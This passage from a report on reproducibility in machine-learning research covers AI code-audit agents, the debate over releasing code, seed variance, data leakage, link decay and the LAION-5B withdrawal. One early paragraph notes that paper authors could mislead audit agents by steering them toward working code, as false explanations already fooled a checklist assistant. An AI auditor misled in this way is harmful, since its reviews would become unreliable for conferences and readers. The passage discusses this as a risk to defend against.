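Much of that reduction is probably desirable, since an explanation from the authors can settle a false alarm. But the checklist also led agents to miss at least one real problem. The authors had told them to assemble one table from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did so. One of the agents without it checked the program that had generated the data and found that the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

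Authors could exploit this by directing the agent to the parts of the code that work, much as false explanations fooled the checklist assistant. A conference could reduce the risk by running the audit both with and without the authors' instructions and having a person review the differences.

#### Changing its mind

With the completed checklists, the three audits of the same 39 results flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them for action. The totals are fairly close, but the agents may have disagreed about more results than the totals suggest. In Akata's experiment of more than 18,000 attempts at four scientific tasks, about 54% of the variation in outcomes came from repeating the same set-up. Changing the model, the time limit and the instructions accounted for the rest.

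A paper that fails one audit might therefore pass the next unchanged. That matters little if the result is a private list of things to check, but it would be unfair for a conference to reject papers based on a single audit. Repeating the audit would help with random mistakes, but not with mistakes the agent makes every time.

### What an audit costs

AI agents can now read code cheaply. The agents in *ReproRepo* cost between $0.22 and $4.07 per run on average, and the best cost $1.26. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.7, cost more than three times as much as GPT-5.5 and anticipated slightly fewer complaints. At $1.26 per paper, it would cost a conference about $7,000 to have an agent read the code of 5,600 papers, roughly the current size of NeurIPS (own calculation).

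Audits that run code take longer. Udell's take about 40 minutes per paper, which was also the median for Dong and colleagues' repeated audits with completed checklists. In those audits, agents read and wrote an average of 25 million tokens per paper. These figures exclude repeating a large training run, which could easily take more time and computing than everything else.

People's time may be a bigger constraint than money. If AuditOwl found as many discrepancies per paper across 5,600 papers as it did in its sample, people would have to deal with about 34,000 findings. At ten minutes each, that is around 700 working days (own calculation). This is far less time than evaluating artefacts by hand would take, but too much to add to reviewers' existing work without acknowledging it.

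Reviewers often aren't allowed to use these tools on their own. Udell surveyed the policies of journals in optimisation and management science and found none that let reviewers freely upload confidential submissions to public AI services. So either the journal has to run the audit on a system it controls, or the authors have to run it before they submit.

The second option is attractive because authors can recognise a false alarm in seconds and fix a real mistake before anyone else sees it. Iversen and colleagues designed AuditOwl partly for this purpose. However, careless or dishonest authors are the least likely to run such an agent, and those who do can ignore what it finds. Udell suggests that journals begin with volunteers. The agent would gather evidence without giving a score, and authors could respond before anyone circulated the findings.

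## Does rerunning the authors' code show that a result is true?

Successfully rerunning a paper's code shows that the code produces the published numbers. The paper's claim may still be false, because a rerun repeats the authors' bugs, random seeds and choice of test data. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, concluded that exact repetition was "not worth having".

### Why Drummond wanted experiments to change

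Sonnenburg and colleagues wrote that sharing the full code would make results easy to reproduce. In a reply two years later, Chris Drummond, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, called exact repetition "replicability" and kept "reproducibility" for tests that change something. According to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, he was apparently the first to swap the two words' meanings.

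His main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the intervals between eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io grew shorter as the Earth approached Jupiter and longer as it moved away. He proposed that this was because light takes time to travel. Many astronomers thought the cause was more likely something about the orbits of Jupiter and its moons. If Rømer had lent a sceptic his telescope and notes, the sceptic would have seen the same eclipses at the same times, and either explanation could still have been right. Most scientists accepted Rømer's explanation after 1729, when James Bradley found small shifts in the positions of stars that a finite speed of light would also explain and that had nothing to do with Jupiter's orbit.

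Drummond concluded from this that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it adds. He argued that scientists accept an idea, and that any one experiment matters only as support for it. A rerun tests little more than whether the authors ran the experiment they reported. Drummond thought fraud was too rare to justify such checks and expected them to spread distrust.

Drummond also objected to the extra work for authors, who would have to prepare all their materials, and for reviewers, who would have to deal with them. He expected few reviewers to study the scripts closely, and he thought those who only confirmed that the scripts redrew the tables would learn little about whether the research was valid. Sonnenburg and colleagues had cited a dispute in JMLR over a failed reproduction as a reason to share code. Drummond replied that a public argument had settled the dispute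 well enough, and that JMLR needed a letters section more than an archive of experiments. He accepted that there might be other good reasons to publish software.

### Could released code make papers worse?

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that releasing code can do harm. If a paper comes without code, other researchers must build the method from the text. If they fail, they ask the authors for help or drop the method, so the methods that spread are ones that others have rebuilt. Authors who want users therefore have to write clearly. Once the code is public, people can use and cite the method without understanding the paper, and authors can leave awkward details out of the text because the code contains them. Reviewers may see that the code works and never check whether it does what the text describes. Raff and Farris call this a moral hazard,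 because the code protects authors from the consequences of an unclear paper.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. It became very popular, and researchers studied it using the original program or direct translations of it. Nobody publicly documented for six years that the program follows different steps from those in the paper. They think the field would have been better off in the long run if the code had stayed private, because failed attempts to rebuild the method would have forced its inventors to explain it properly.

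They also discuss Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It is simple enough that many people have reimplemented it. The code records the default settings, but readers need the text to learn why the authors chose them, and the paper doesn't explain this. Other researchers later found that changing one of those settings, or correcting a detail of the mathematics, could improve results considerably.

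The word2vec case also supports releasing code, because someone discovered the mismatch by comparing the program with the paper. Without the program, the inventors might have published a clearer account, or other researchers might have given up on a useful method. Pressure to explain also works only if authors respond, and nearly half of those Raff wrote to never did.

Raff's own results are weak evidence against the moral hazard that sharing code makes authors careless in writing their papers. If it did, papers with code should have been harder to reproduce from the text alone, but he found no sign of that. His sample ended in 2017, when most authors who shared code did so by choice, so authors who share it under pressure may behave differently. Raff and Farris say they are not sure how to design a good experiment on the question. They don't want authors to stop sharing code, but they oppose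 making it compulsory, and they ask conferences to give reviewers explicit standards for judging reproducibility.

### A wrong ranking that reproduces perfectly

Suppose that method A is truly 0.3 percentage points more accurate than method B, averaged over all possible random seeds. Individual runs of each method vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If an author trains each method once, the gap between the two scores has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of

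√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

B scores higher than A whenever the gap falls below zero, which is 0.3 / 0.71 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations below the average gap. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens about 34% of the time.

An unlucky author might therefore get 90.4% for B and 90.1% for A, and publish the wrong ranking together with the code and the seeds. Anyone who reruns the code with those seeds will get 90.4% and 90.1% again, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A hundred successful reruns would be no better evidence for B than the first run was. More seeds would help, though slowly (own calculations):

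| Runs of each method | Chance that B has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 3% |

The author would need about 45 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. An author who trains B five times and reports only the best score inflates B's result by nearly 0.6 points on average, about twice A's real lead.

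Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, showed that this happens with real image classifiers. They trained ten well-known models on six datasets, using ten seeds for each combination. They did this once with settings other researchers had published for one family of models, and again after tuning each model separately. Then they repeatedly picked one run per model at random and ranked the models, treating each set of runs as if it were the results of one published paper.

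In both versions, the model that did best with one seed often did worse than another model when the seed changed, especially on the easier datasets. The ranking changed greatly between seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but was much steadier on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. Authors can't tell how stable their own ranking is without training each model several times. They are usually advised to fix the seed so that an experiment can be repeated, but results from a single seed are evidence only about that seed.

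The experiment covered only image classification, and it probably understates the problem, because Bouthillier and colleagues did not vary how the data were split or the random element in the tuning. Some findings still held. For example, a modified version of ResNet, a popular network, generally did better than the original, as its inventors had claimed, although the original matched or beat it on some datasets.

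Bouthillier and colleagues argue that sharing code can at best help other teams get the same or similar numbers, and doesn't show that the conclusion would hold in a different experimental set-up. They give the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. Many teams confirmed that it helps large networks, but later work discredited its inventors' explanation of why. Rerunning the code, or even using the technique successfully, would not have shown that the explanation was wrong, however many times teams did it.

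Bouthillier and colleagues still thought that sharing code was valuable for exploring new ideas quickly, and they published their own code along with the data from their experiments.

### How leakage survives a rerun

Running more seeds doesn't help if every run has the same flaw. Suppose half of the 2,000 test photographs in the leaky version of the moth experiment show moths that also appear in training. The extra background in the new crops then helps the network recognise those moths.

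| Test photographs | Correct with new crops | Correct with old crops |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of moths that also appear in training | 980 | 930 |
| 1,000 of moths that do not | 880 | 890 |
| All 2,000 | 1,860 (93%) | 1,820 (91%) |

The new crops score higher overall but slightly lower on unfamiliar moths, which matter most to a biologist in the field. Rerunning the code gives 93% and 91% every time, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The paper might say only that the authors divided the photographs at random, which would seem reasonable to a reader. Someone with the data and the list of test photographs could look up which moth is in each one and find the problem in an afternoon.

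Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected cases from other sciences that use machine learning. They found 22 papers reporting such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the project's website, listed 648 affected studies in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types, in three groups:

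- **Training and test data mix.** For example, researchers choose the most useful inputs by looking at all the data, including the test cases.
- **The model has an input that gives away the answer.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test cases differ from the ones that the claim covers.** A study of tissue images made a claim about new patients but tested its model on patients who were also in the training data.

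The totals are not failure rates, because the reviews behind them were not a random sample and some examined a single flawed study. The definition of leakage is also broad enough to include biased selection of test cases, which earlier researchers had not always called leakage. But most reviewers read only the text of the studies, so they would have missed errors visible only in the code.

### What the code revealed about civil-war prediction

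Kapoor and Narayanan then closely examined research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had begun to make these predictions from information such as a country's wealth and system of government, and some reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers, found 124, and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data.

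They found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals. In one, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two sets. Two other teams incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth gave its models inputs that stood in for the outcome.

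Because they had the code and data, Kapoor and Narayanan could correct each mistake and run the analysis again. In three papers, the complex models lost their advantage. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 points, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Princeton University notes that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers.

They also found that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. Another paper's test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Its model had a reported score of 0.85 on the same scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the simpler ones it was compared with.

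Kapoor and Narayanan call these reproducibility failures because they define a finding as reproducible only if the analysis is also correct. All four flawed papers would probably have counted as reproducible under the narrower definition, which requires only that rerunning the code gives the same results.

### Where the two sides really differ

The civil-war study confirms Drummond's view of reruns and answers his objection to releasing code. He treated code mainly as instructions for repeating an experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan used it as evidence of what the authors had done, then changed it to see whether the conclusion still held. Drummond wanted this kind of test, and it required the original materials.

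An independent experiment might have exposed the same false claims, as Drummond could reply, but readers would have had two conflicting results and no way to tell which team had made a mistake. Princeton University's *REFORMS*, the website of a checklist for research that uses machine learning, lists a similar case. Two researchers criticised a flawed study that predicted suicidal thoughts, but could not locate the exact source of its errors because its authors had not released the code that chose the inputs. *Reproducible Pattern Recognition Research* (2016), a case study that also discusses Drummond's argument, argues that people eventually found the errors it discusses without such materials, but that having them would probably have sped up the search.

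Drummond also framed the choice too narrowly by asking whether fraud was common enough to justify the effort. Honest mistakes are a much better reason than fraud for releasing code. AI agents have since found many discrepancies between papers and their code, and in the min-p dispute a public file of ratings revealed a missing baseline.

Rerunning a paper's code can take a lot of time and effort. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the editors of a special journal issue tried to confirm that the code for 12 papers produced the published results. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had succeeded with seven. But a critic looking for data leakage doesn't always need to regenerate every table, and AI agents can now read a repository for a few dollars.

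Both sides can agree that a successful rerun is weak evidence for a claim. They disagree about whether the other uses of code are worth the authors' time, and whether authors who share code will write worse papers. The civil-war study is good evidence on the first question, but nobody has properly tested the second. For now, the case for releasing code is stronger, provided that reviewers still expect the text to explain the method.

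*Reproducible Research* (2020) argues that reproducibility doesn't prevent poor analysis but gives people a basis for discussing what might be wrong and how to fix it. A badge for a successful rerun should therefore mean that readers can inspect and test the work, not that its claim is true.

### What catches the errors that a rerun repeats

Different checks catch different errors, and most of them require somebody to change part of the experiment.

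| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Any mistake in the original code, data or comparison |
| Reading the code and data | Bugs, leakage, steps that differ from the text | Runs that the authors discarded |
| Several seeds with error bars | A lucky run | Leakage or a bug that affects every run |
| Tuned baselines | A gain that comes from tuning only the new method | Leakage |
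| Reimplementation | Bugs in the original program, details missing from the text | A faulty split or dataset that both teams use |
| New data | Results that hold for only one collection | An input that gives away the answer in the new data too |
| REFORMS checklist | Problems that the authors had not considered | False or mistaken answers |

Baselines, the existing methods with which authors compare a new one, need particular attention because a weak baseline can mislead a whole line of research. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which researchers took a method that assigns several labels to one item and adapted it to a new task, but kept its old hyperparameters. Later teams compared their methods with this badly tuned version. When somebody tuned it for the new task, none of the later methods improved on it. Rerunning the code from any of those papers would have reproduced the false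 gain, and running it with more random seeds would only have made the gain look more certain.

Authors have often reported less about baselines than about their own methods. Pineau surveyed 50 reinforcement-learning papers from 2018 and found that 90% gave all the hyperparameters for the proposed algorithm, compared with 60% for the baselines. More than half linked to code, but only 5% tested whether their results were statistically significant. A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget, as Bouthillier and colleagues did in the second version of their experiment.

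Reimplementing a method and testing it on new data come closest to what Drummond asked for, but they can still repeat a flaw in the original study. Epic, a US health-technology company, supplied hospitals with a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. Doctors usually prescribe them after diagnosing sepsis, so this input would reveal the diagnosis in many hospitals' records, and the program might do just as well in a test on another hospital's data. Catching this flaw requires checking whether each input would be available when the program makes its prediction.

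Nineteen researchers from several disciplines wrote the 32-item REFORMS checklist, which covers a study from its goals to its limitations. Authors must justify every input, explain how they kept the training and test data separate, and say how they dealt with duplicates or repeated observations of the same person. They must also justify their baselines, estimate uncertainty, and give evidence that the result holds beyond their own data. For code, they must go further than the NeurIPS checklist requires and provide an identifier for the exact version and, where possible, one script that produces every result.

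REFORMS also includes questions about which population the claim covers and in which contexts the authors would not expect it to hold. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the original NeurIPS checklist had no such questions, since papers on new methods often aim only to improve a benchmark score. They wrote REFORMS for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or war, but parts of it would also suit the moth paper. Naming the population would make the moth researchers decide whether their claim was about these particular moths or moths in general. They might then notice that their test set was wrong for a claim about moths in general.

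There is little evidence that such forms prevent errors. Kapoor and colleagues based REFORMS on a review of known mistakes and on agreement among experts. This is a sensible way to choose the questions, but it does not show that authors who answer them make fewer mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan tried an earlier 21-question form on the four flawed civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error, but they already knew where the errors were. They also warn that a wrong answer could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

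## How long do shared code and data stay usable?

A release that works when it is published can stop working within a few years, even if nobody changes it. Suppose the moth researchers posted their code on GitHub in 2022. By 2026 the student who owned the account may have deleted the account, and a library may have dropped a function that the code calls. If the dataset was only a list of web addresses, some of the photographs are probably no longer online. If a commercial language model helped to label the moths, its maker may have retired it.

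### Links that lead nowhere

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, tried to download the code for papers published at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. A language model picked the link in each paper most likely to lead to its code. For papers from 2021, between 23% and 34% of these links failed, depending on the conference. For papers from 2025, between 21% and 29% failed at four of the five conferences (own calculations).

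Age explains little of these high failure rates. At those four conferences, links from 2021 failed only two to seven percentage points more often than links from 2025. Many of the other failed links probably never worked, because the authors had not made the repository public or the model had picked the wrong link. At the fifth conference, NeurIPS, 41% of the 2025 links failed. The model had found a code link in 96% of that year's papers, which is hard to believe. It may have mistaken links in the published checklist for links to code.

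An older count also suggests that authors rarely delete repositories soon after publication. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that only 4 of 342 repositories from software-engineering papers had disappeared.

Even a working link may lead to a repository with little or no code. About a fifth of the 2025 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded contained no training or test code (own calculation). They also mention repositories that have displayed "code coming soon" for more than a year. For 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, they found training or test code for 49% (own calculation). In the survey of 56,800 papers, the language model could not open links and counted 69% of that year's empirical papers as having open code. The two studies cover different sets of papers, but empty and broken links probably account for part of the gap.

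Datasets have similar problems. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that broken links and inaccessible sources are common in research on recommender systems, even though most studies use well-known public datasets. Authors also often don't make clear which version of a dataset they used.

### Old code meets new libraries

Most machine-learning programs are in Python and call libraries that other people maintain. When the maintainers rename or remove a function, any program that calls it crashes unless the user installs the old version of the library.

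Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *TimeMachine-bench*, measured how often newer library versions break older code. They ran the automated tests of Python projects from GitHub twice, first with the library versions available when the code was written and then with those available on 31 July 2025. Of the projects that passed every test with the old versions, 36.8% failed at least one with the new ones.

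One of these projects, an April 2023 program for checking genetic data, added rows to a table with "append", a function that the pandas library had since removed. Calling another function instead fixed the problem. In a set of 100 broken projects, the typical repair changed two lines, and an experienced programmer fixed 64 of the projects in under 15 minutes each. But the team had left out projects that took more than two hours to fix, so these figures understate the work needed to repair broken code in general.

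The 36.8% may not apply to research code either. All the projects had tests and a list of the libraries they needed, but many research repositories have neither. Tests also miss changes in any behaviour they don't cover. If a new version of a library changed a default setting, the moth program might run without an error and report 92% instead of 93%.

In *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery*, Nyyssölä, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) tested research code by giving an AI agent 83 repositories linked from papers on finding anomalies in software logs, with 20 minutes per repository.

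| Outcome | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 1 |
| Ran after a minor repair | 23 |
| Ran only partly or failed, with serious problems | 22 |
| Could not run at all | 22 |
| Out of time | 15 |

Owners had deleted most of the 22 repositories that could not run at all, made them private or left them empty. The agent had no graphics processor and could retry a failed script only once, so a patient person with better hardware would have got more of the repositories to work. But the agent checked only that a program produced some output, not that the output was right. Only LogLead ran as published. Its developers have maintained it since publication, partly because students use it in a course.

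Few projects get that kind of care. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 repositories for testing how well models perform on difficult inputs. By January 2026, 22 of them had gone at least 180 days without a change, and the estimated median time before a project became inactive for that long was about 3.4 years. An inactive project may still work perfectly with its original libraries, but a user who reports a problem may never get an answer.

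### What authors could have left in the repository

Authors can slow this decay by listing exact library versions and including tests. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, looked for signs of such practices in 3,474 repositories linked from 2024 papers at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS.

At ICML, 95% of the repositories had a README, but at most 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the libraries a program needs. About a quarter were packaged so that others can install the code with one command and call it from another program. Few repositories at any of the three conferences had a folder of tests, and fewer still ran tests automatically. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for the library lists, yet its papers were no more likely to have them.

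Missing version information is probably a bigger problem than the 39.2% figure indicates. Wolter and Veeramacheneni checked only whether repositories had files listing their libraries, and such a file may name pandas without giving a version. The installer then fetches a recent version, which is how many of the projects in *TimeMachine-bench* broke. Of the medical repositories that Sounack and colleagues examined, 37.6% listed their libraries, but fewer than six in ten of those restricted the versions. However, Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched only the top folder of each repository for certain file names, so they would have missed lists stored elsewhere.

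Recording the exact versions takes a single command, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Tests take more work. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that testing a training program can be slow and expensive, and that teams who skip it may publish sooner. Still, the moth researchers could write a test that trains on ten photographs for a few seconds. It would not verify the 93%, but it would reveal a missing function immediately.

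### Models that their makers retire

Researchers who use a commercial language model usually send it text over the internet and never have a copy of the model. If the company replaces the model or switches it off, the researchers can't restore it from the files in their repository.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two leading 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed at first to have complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team fully reproduced none of them, partly reproduced two, and could not reproduce the other three.

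Retired models were one of several obstacles. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and 15 provided material too incomplete to use. Among the 18 that looked promising, the team found the following problems, often several in the same paper.

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting library versions | 6 |
| Bugs in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
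| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not run | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Retired web service | 1 |

A model's name can still work after the model behind it has changed. "GPT-4" referred to a series of dated versions, and ten of the 18 papers did not specify one in their code. One of the five studies that ran had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 new runs with a version from June 2023, the success rate was about 46% to 55%. The original paper did not specify which version it used, so it is impossible to tell whether the model, the settings or an error in the original figure explains the difference.

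OpenAI says it does not change a dated version of a model in ways that affect the model's answers. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Researchers could check by sending the same questions to the same version every month, but only until OpenAI retires it.

"None fully reproduced" is also a strict verdict. For each measurement, the team repeated the experiment up to 30 times and checked whether the published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. One study had 32 such measurements, and 25 fell inside. Even if nothing had changed, all 32 would fall inside only about 19% of the time, assuming the measurements were independent (own calculation). Most of the misses in that study were tiny. The translation study is much stronger evidence of a real problem, because its published figure was more than 24 points above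 the top of the new range.

Researchers can at least save every prompt and answer. Others can then check the scoring, but they cannot find out how the model would have answered a different prompt. A model with open weights is safer because anyone can keep a copy.

### What happened after LAION-5B was withdrawn

LAION-5B listed the web addresses and captions of more than 5.85 billion images. LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled it, did not store the images, so users had to download them from the original websites. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that this made the dataset impossible to rebuild in full, because images disappear from the web. Someone could also take over an old address and put a different image there.

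In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the dataset down. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the list against child-protection organisations' records of known illegal images and web addresses (LAION, 2024). According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links and was left with about 5.5 billion pairs. The new version has about 350 million fewer pairs than the original, a ​much larger drop than the removed links can explain, so researchers should not treat the two as interchangeable.

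The withdrawal was clearly right, but for eight months nobody could obtain the dataset from its makers to rerun an experiment. Since then, new teams have had to use a different version. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), one of the affected papers, includes a note about the illegal material and names another dataset, COYO-700M, for further work. It states that this choice guarantees reproducibility. That may be true of the later experiments, but it does not help anybody rerun those that used LAION.

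Some models trained on the data were taken down too. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford researchers wanted people to stop distributing such models where feasible, and that the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Any program that fetched the model from Runway's page would then have failed.

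Other products of the dataset stayed in use. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) describes PLIP, a model for medical images whose developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, and warns that models often remain online after the datasets behind them are withdrawn. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that researchers still judged new image generators with a LAION program that scores how attractive images are. Withdrawing a dataset is therefore more likely to stop people from checking the data than from using what others built with it.

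### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and ranked their results, became part of Meta in 2019. Users were assured at the time that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource", according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Meta closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA hopes to replace Papers with Code, so it has an interest in stressing the loss, but Coursera gives the same month.

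When Papers with Code closed, users lost the live leaderboards and the service that let other programs query them. They also lost a place where anyone could add a result or link a paper to an independent implementation. López-Moreno and colleagues say that some of this information cannot be fully recovered. But CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · API Reference* (2026) notes that GitHub still hosts the last public snapshot, with files on papers, methods, datasets and results. Much of the record up to the closure therefore survives, and its licence lets anyone copy it.

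Nobody has fully replaced the service. Hugging Face took over part of its role, but according to López-Moreno and colleagues, it accepts results only for models that are public on its own site and work with its evaluation tools. In 2026, someone looking for the best published result on an obscure benchmark may once again have to search the papers.

### What the remedies preserve

A GitHub link works only as long as both the account's owner and the company keep the code online. When the code-hosting site Gitorious closed in June 2015, links to its projects broke, including those to parmap, a program described in a published paper. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) explains that readers can still get parmap with its full development history because Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, had copied everything on Gitorious.

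Anyone can ask Software Heritage to copy a public repository, so a reader who relies on the moth code doesn't have to wait for its authors to do so. The archive gives each version, file and line of code an identifier computed from its content. On Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, authors upload a fixed set of files, which can include data and trained models. They receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the right page if the archive changes its web address. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) points out that such deposits lose the code's development history. The moth researchers would do best to use Software Heritage for the code and Zenodo for the photographs.

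Both services are free, but few authors use archives. Of the medical repositories that Sounack and colleagues could examine, 83.4% were on GitHub and 3.4% on Zenodo.

Archives can close as well. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) counted 19,248 references in scholarly works to material in repositories that no longer exist. Almost 37% of those works cited material that was already gone when the work was published. An identifier works only as long as an organisation keeps the files it points to, which is a good reason to store copies in more than one place.

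None of these archives keeps old code running. To keep it running, authors can build a container, a package that includes the program, its libraries and most of the operating system. A container still needs compatible hardware, and it cannot include a commercial model that runs on a company's servers. Fujii and colleagues used a simpler method that also works for code that never had a container. Their software hides every library version released after a chosen date, so the installer can choose only from versions that existed then. This works only while the public library index keeps the old versions.

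Under the FAIR principles, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Accessible data need not be public, and the description of a dataset should remain available even after the data are gone. Even a minimal version of the Croissant file that NeurIPS requires for new datasets describes the dataset and its files. If that file remains available, a reader could at least find out what a withdrawn dataset contained.

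| Remedy | What it preserves | Who pays | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | A lasting reference | The archive that registers it | The archive may lose the files or close |
| Zenodo | A fixed copy of code, data or models | CERN and public funders | Old code may not run |
| Software Heritage | Public code and its history | Public institutions and sponsors | Datasets, and old code that no longer runs |
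| Container | The program with its libraries | Authors, in time, and whoever stores it | Hardware and commercial models |
| FAIR principles | Nothing directly; they guide description and storage | Authors, universities and funders | No storage or enforcement |
| Croissant | A description of a dataset | Authors and hosting platforms, in time | The data may still vanish |
| Checks after publication | A record that somebody obtained the results | Volunteers and journals, in time | The code may break after the check |

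The last of these remedies is still mostly a proposal. López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and proceedings to accept reports from independent researchers who have repeated a published experiment. Each paper could earn one badge for a successful run of the authors' code and another for an independent implementation. The journal would link the paper to these reports, including reviewed reports of failure. Volunteers would do the computing, and the journal would have to find reviewers. The proposed first step is a trial with five to ten papers over six months to learn how much work this involves.

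Such a badge would need a date, because code and data can stop meeting its requirements. Angermeir and colleagues looked at papers that had earned the ACM's "Reusable" badge about a year earlier and found that roughly half no longer met its requirements, or perhaps never had. Missing files and poor instructions suggest that some evaluators had been too generous, but an expired repository or a retired model can make work unusable even after a careful check. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose an easier first step, confirming that each code link works by the time the conference opens. A script could do most of this and easily repeat it every year.

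## What counts as open when the artefact is a large model?

The moth researchers could publish everything behind their paper in one repository and one archive of photographs. A large language model has many more parts, some of them enormous. Its maker can release any combination of them, and companies have called very different combinations "open".

Developers build a large language model in stages, each with its own data and code. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers make it more useful by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for completing tasks.

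| Part | What it is | Research that it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's final parameters | Running the model, adapting it, studying what happens inside it |
| Architecture | The design of the network | Loading the weights, comparing this design with others |
| Training code | The programs that adjust the parameters | Repeating the training on a small scale, changing one step to see its effect |
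| Training data | The text and other material that the model learned from | Searching for test questions or private information, tracing an answer to a likely source |
| Data-processing code | The programs that select and clean the raw data | Testing how each filter affects the model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from different points in training | Finding out when the model learned a skill or memorised a passage |
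| Evaluation code | The programs and prompts behind the published scores | Checking the scores, testing other models in the same way |
| Logs | The record of settings, errors and measurements during training | Finding crashes and restarts that the paper leaves out |
| Licence | The legal terms for each part | None by itself, but it determines who may do the rest |

### What people can and can't do with the weights

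Suppose a company releases a model's weights and just enough code to run them, and reports that the model solves 95% of GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the min-p dispute. Anyone with enough computing power can give the model the same problems and check the score. They can also try another sampler, train the model further on Danish tax law, or look for the parts of the network that do arithmetic.

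Researchers can't tell from a model's GSM8K score alone whether it is good at mathematics or has seen the answers, because GSM8K is a public set of problems that may have been in the training data. Radboud University likens this to taking an exam "open book". A researcher with access to the training data could search it for the problems. With only the weights, the researcher has to look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can complete a problem word for word when given the first half. A model may still have benefited from a problem that it can't recite. Writing new problems and comparing the scores is a better test, but the new problems may be harder by accident.

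Nobody can repeat the training from the weights either, because they don't record which texts the company used or which runs it abandoned. Even with a complete release, repeating the training would take a lot of computing. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company Mistral trained this model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. This amounts to nearly 6 million processor-hours, almost a thousand times what the min-p critics used for their experiments on older chips (own calculation). At this scale, other researchers would mostly use the data and code for inspection and small experiments, not for a full rerun.

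Running the largest models is also difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter (own calculation).

### The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over data

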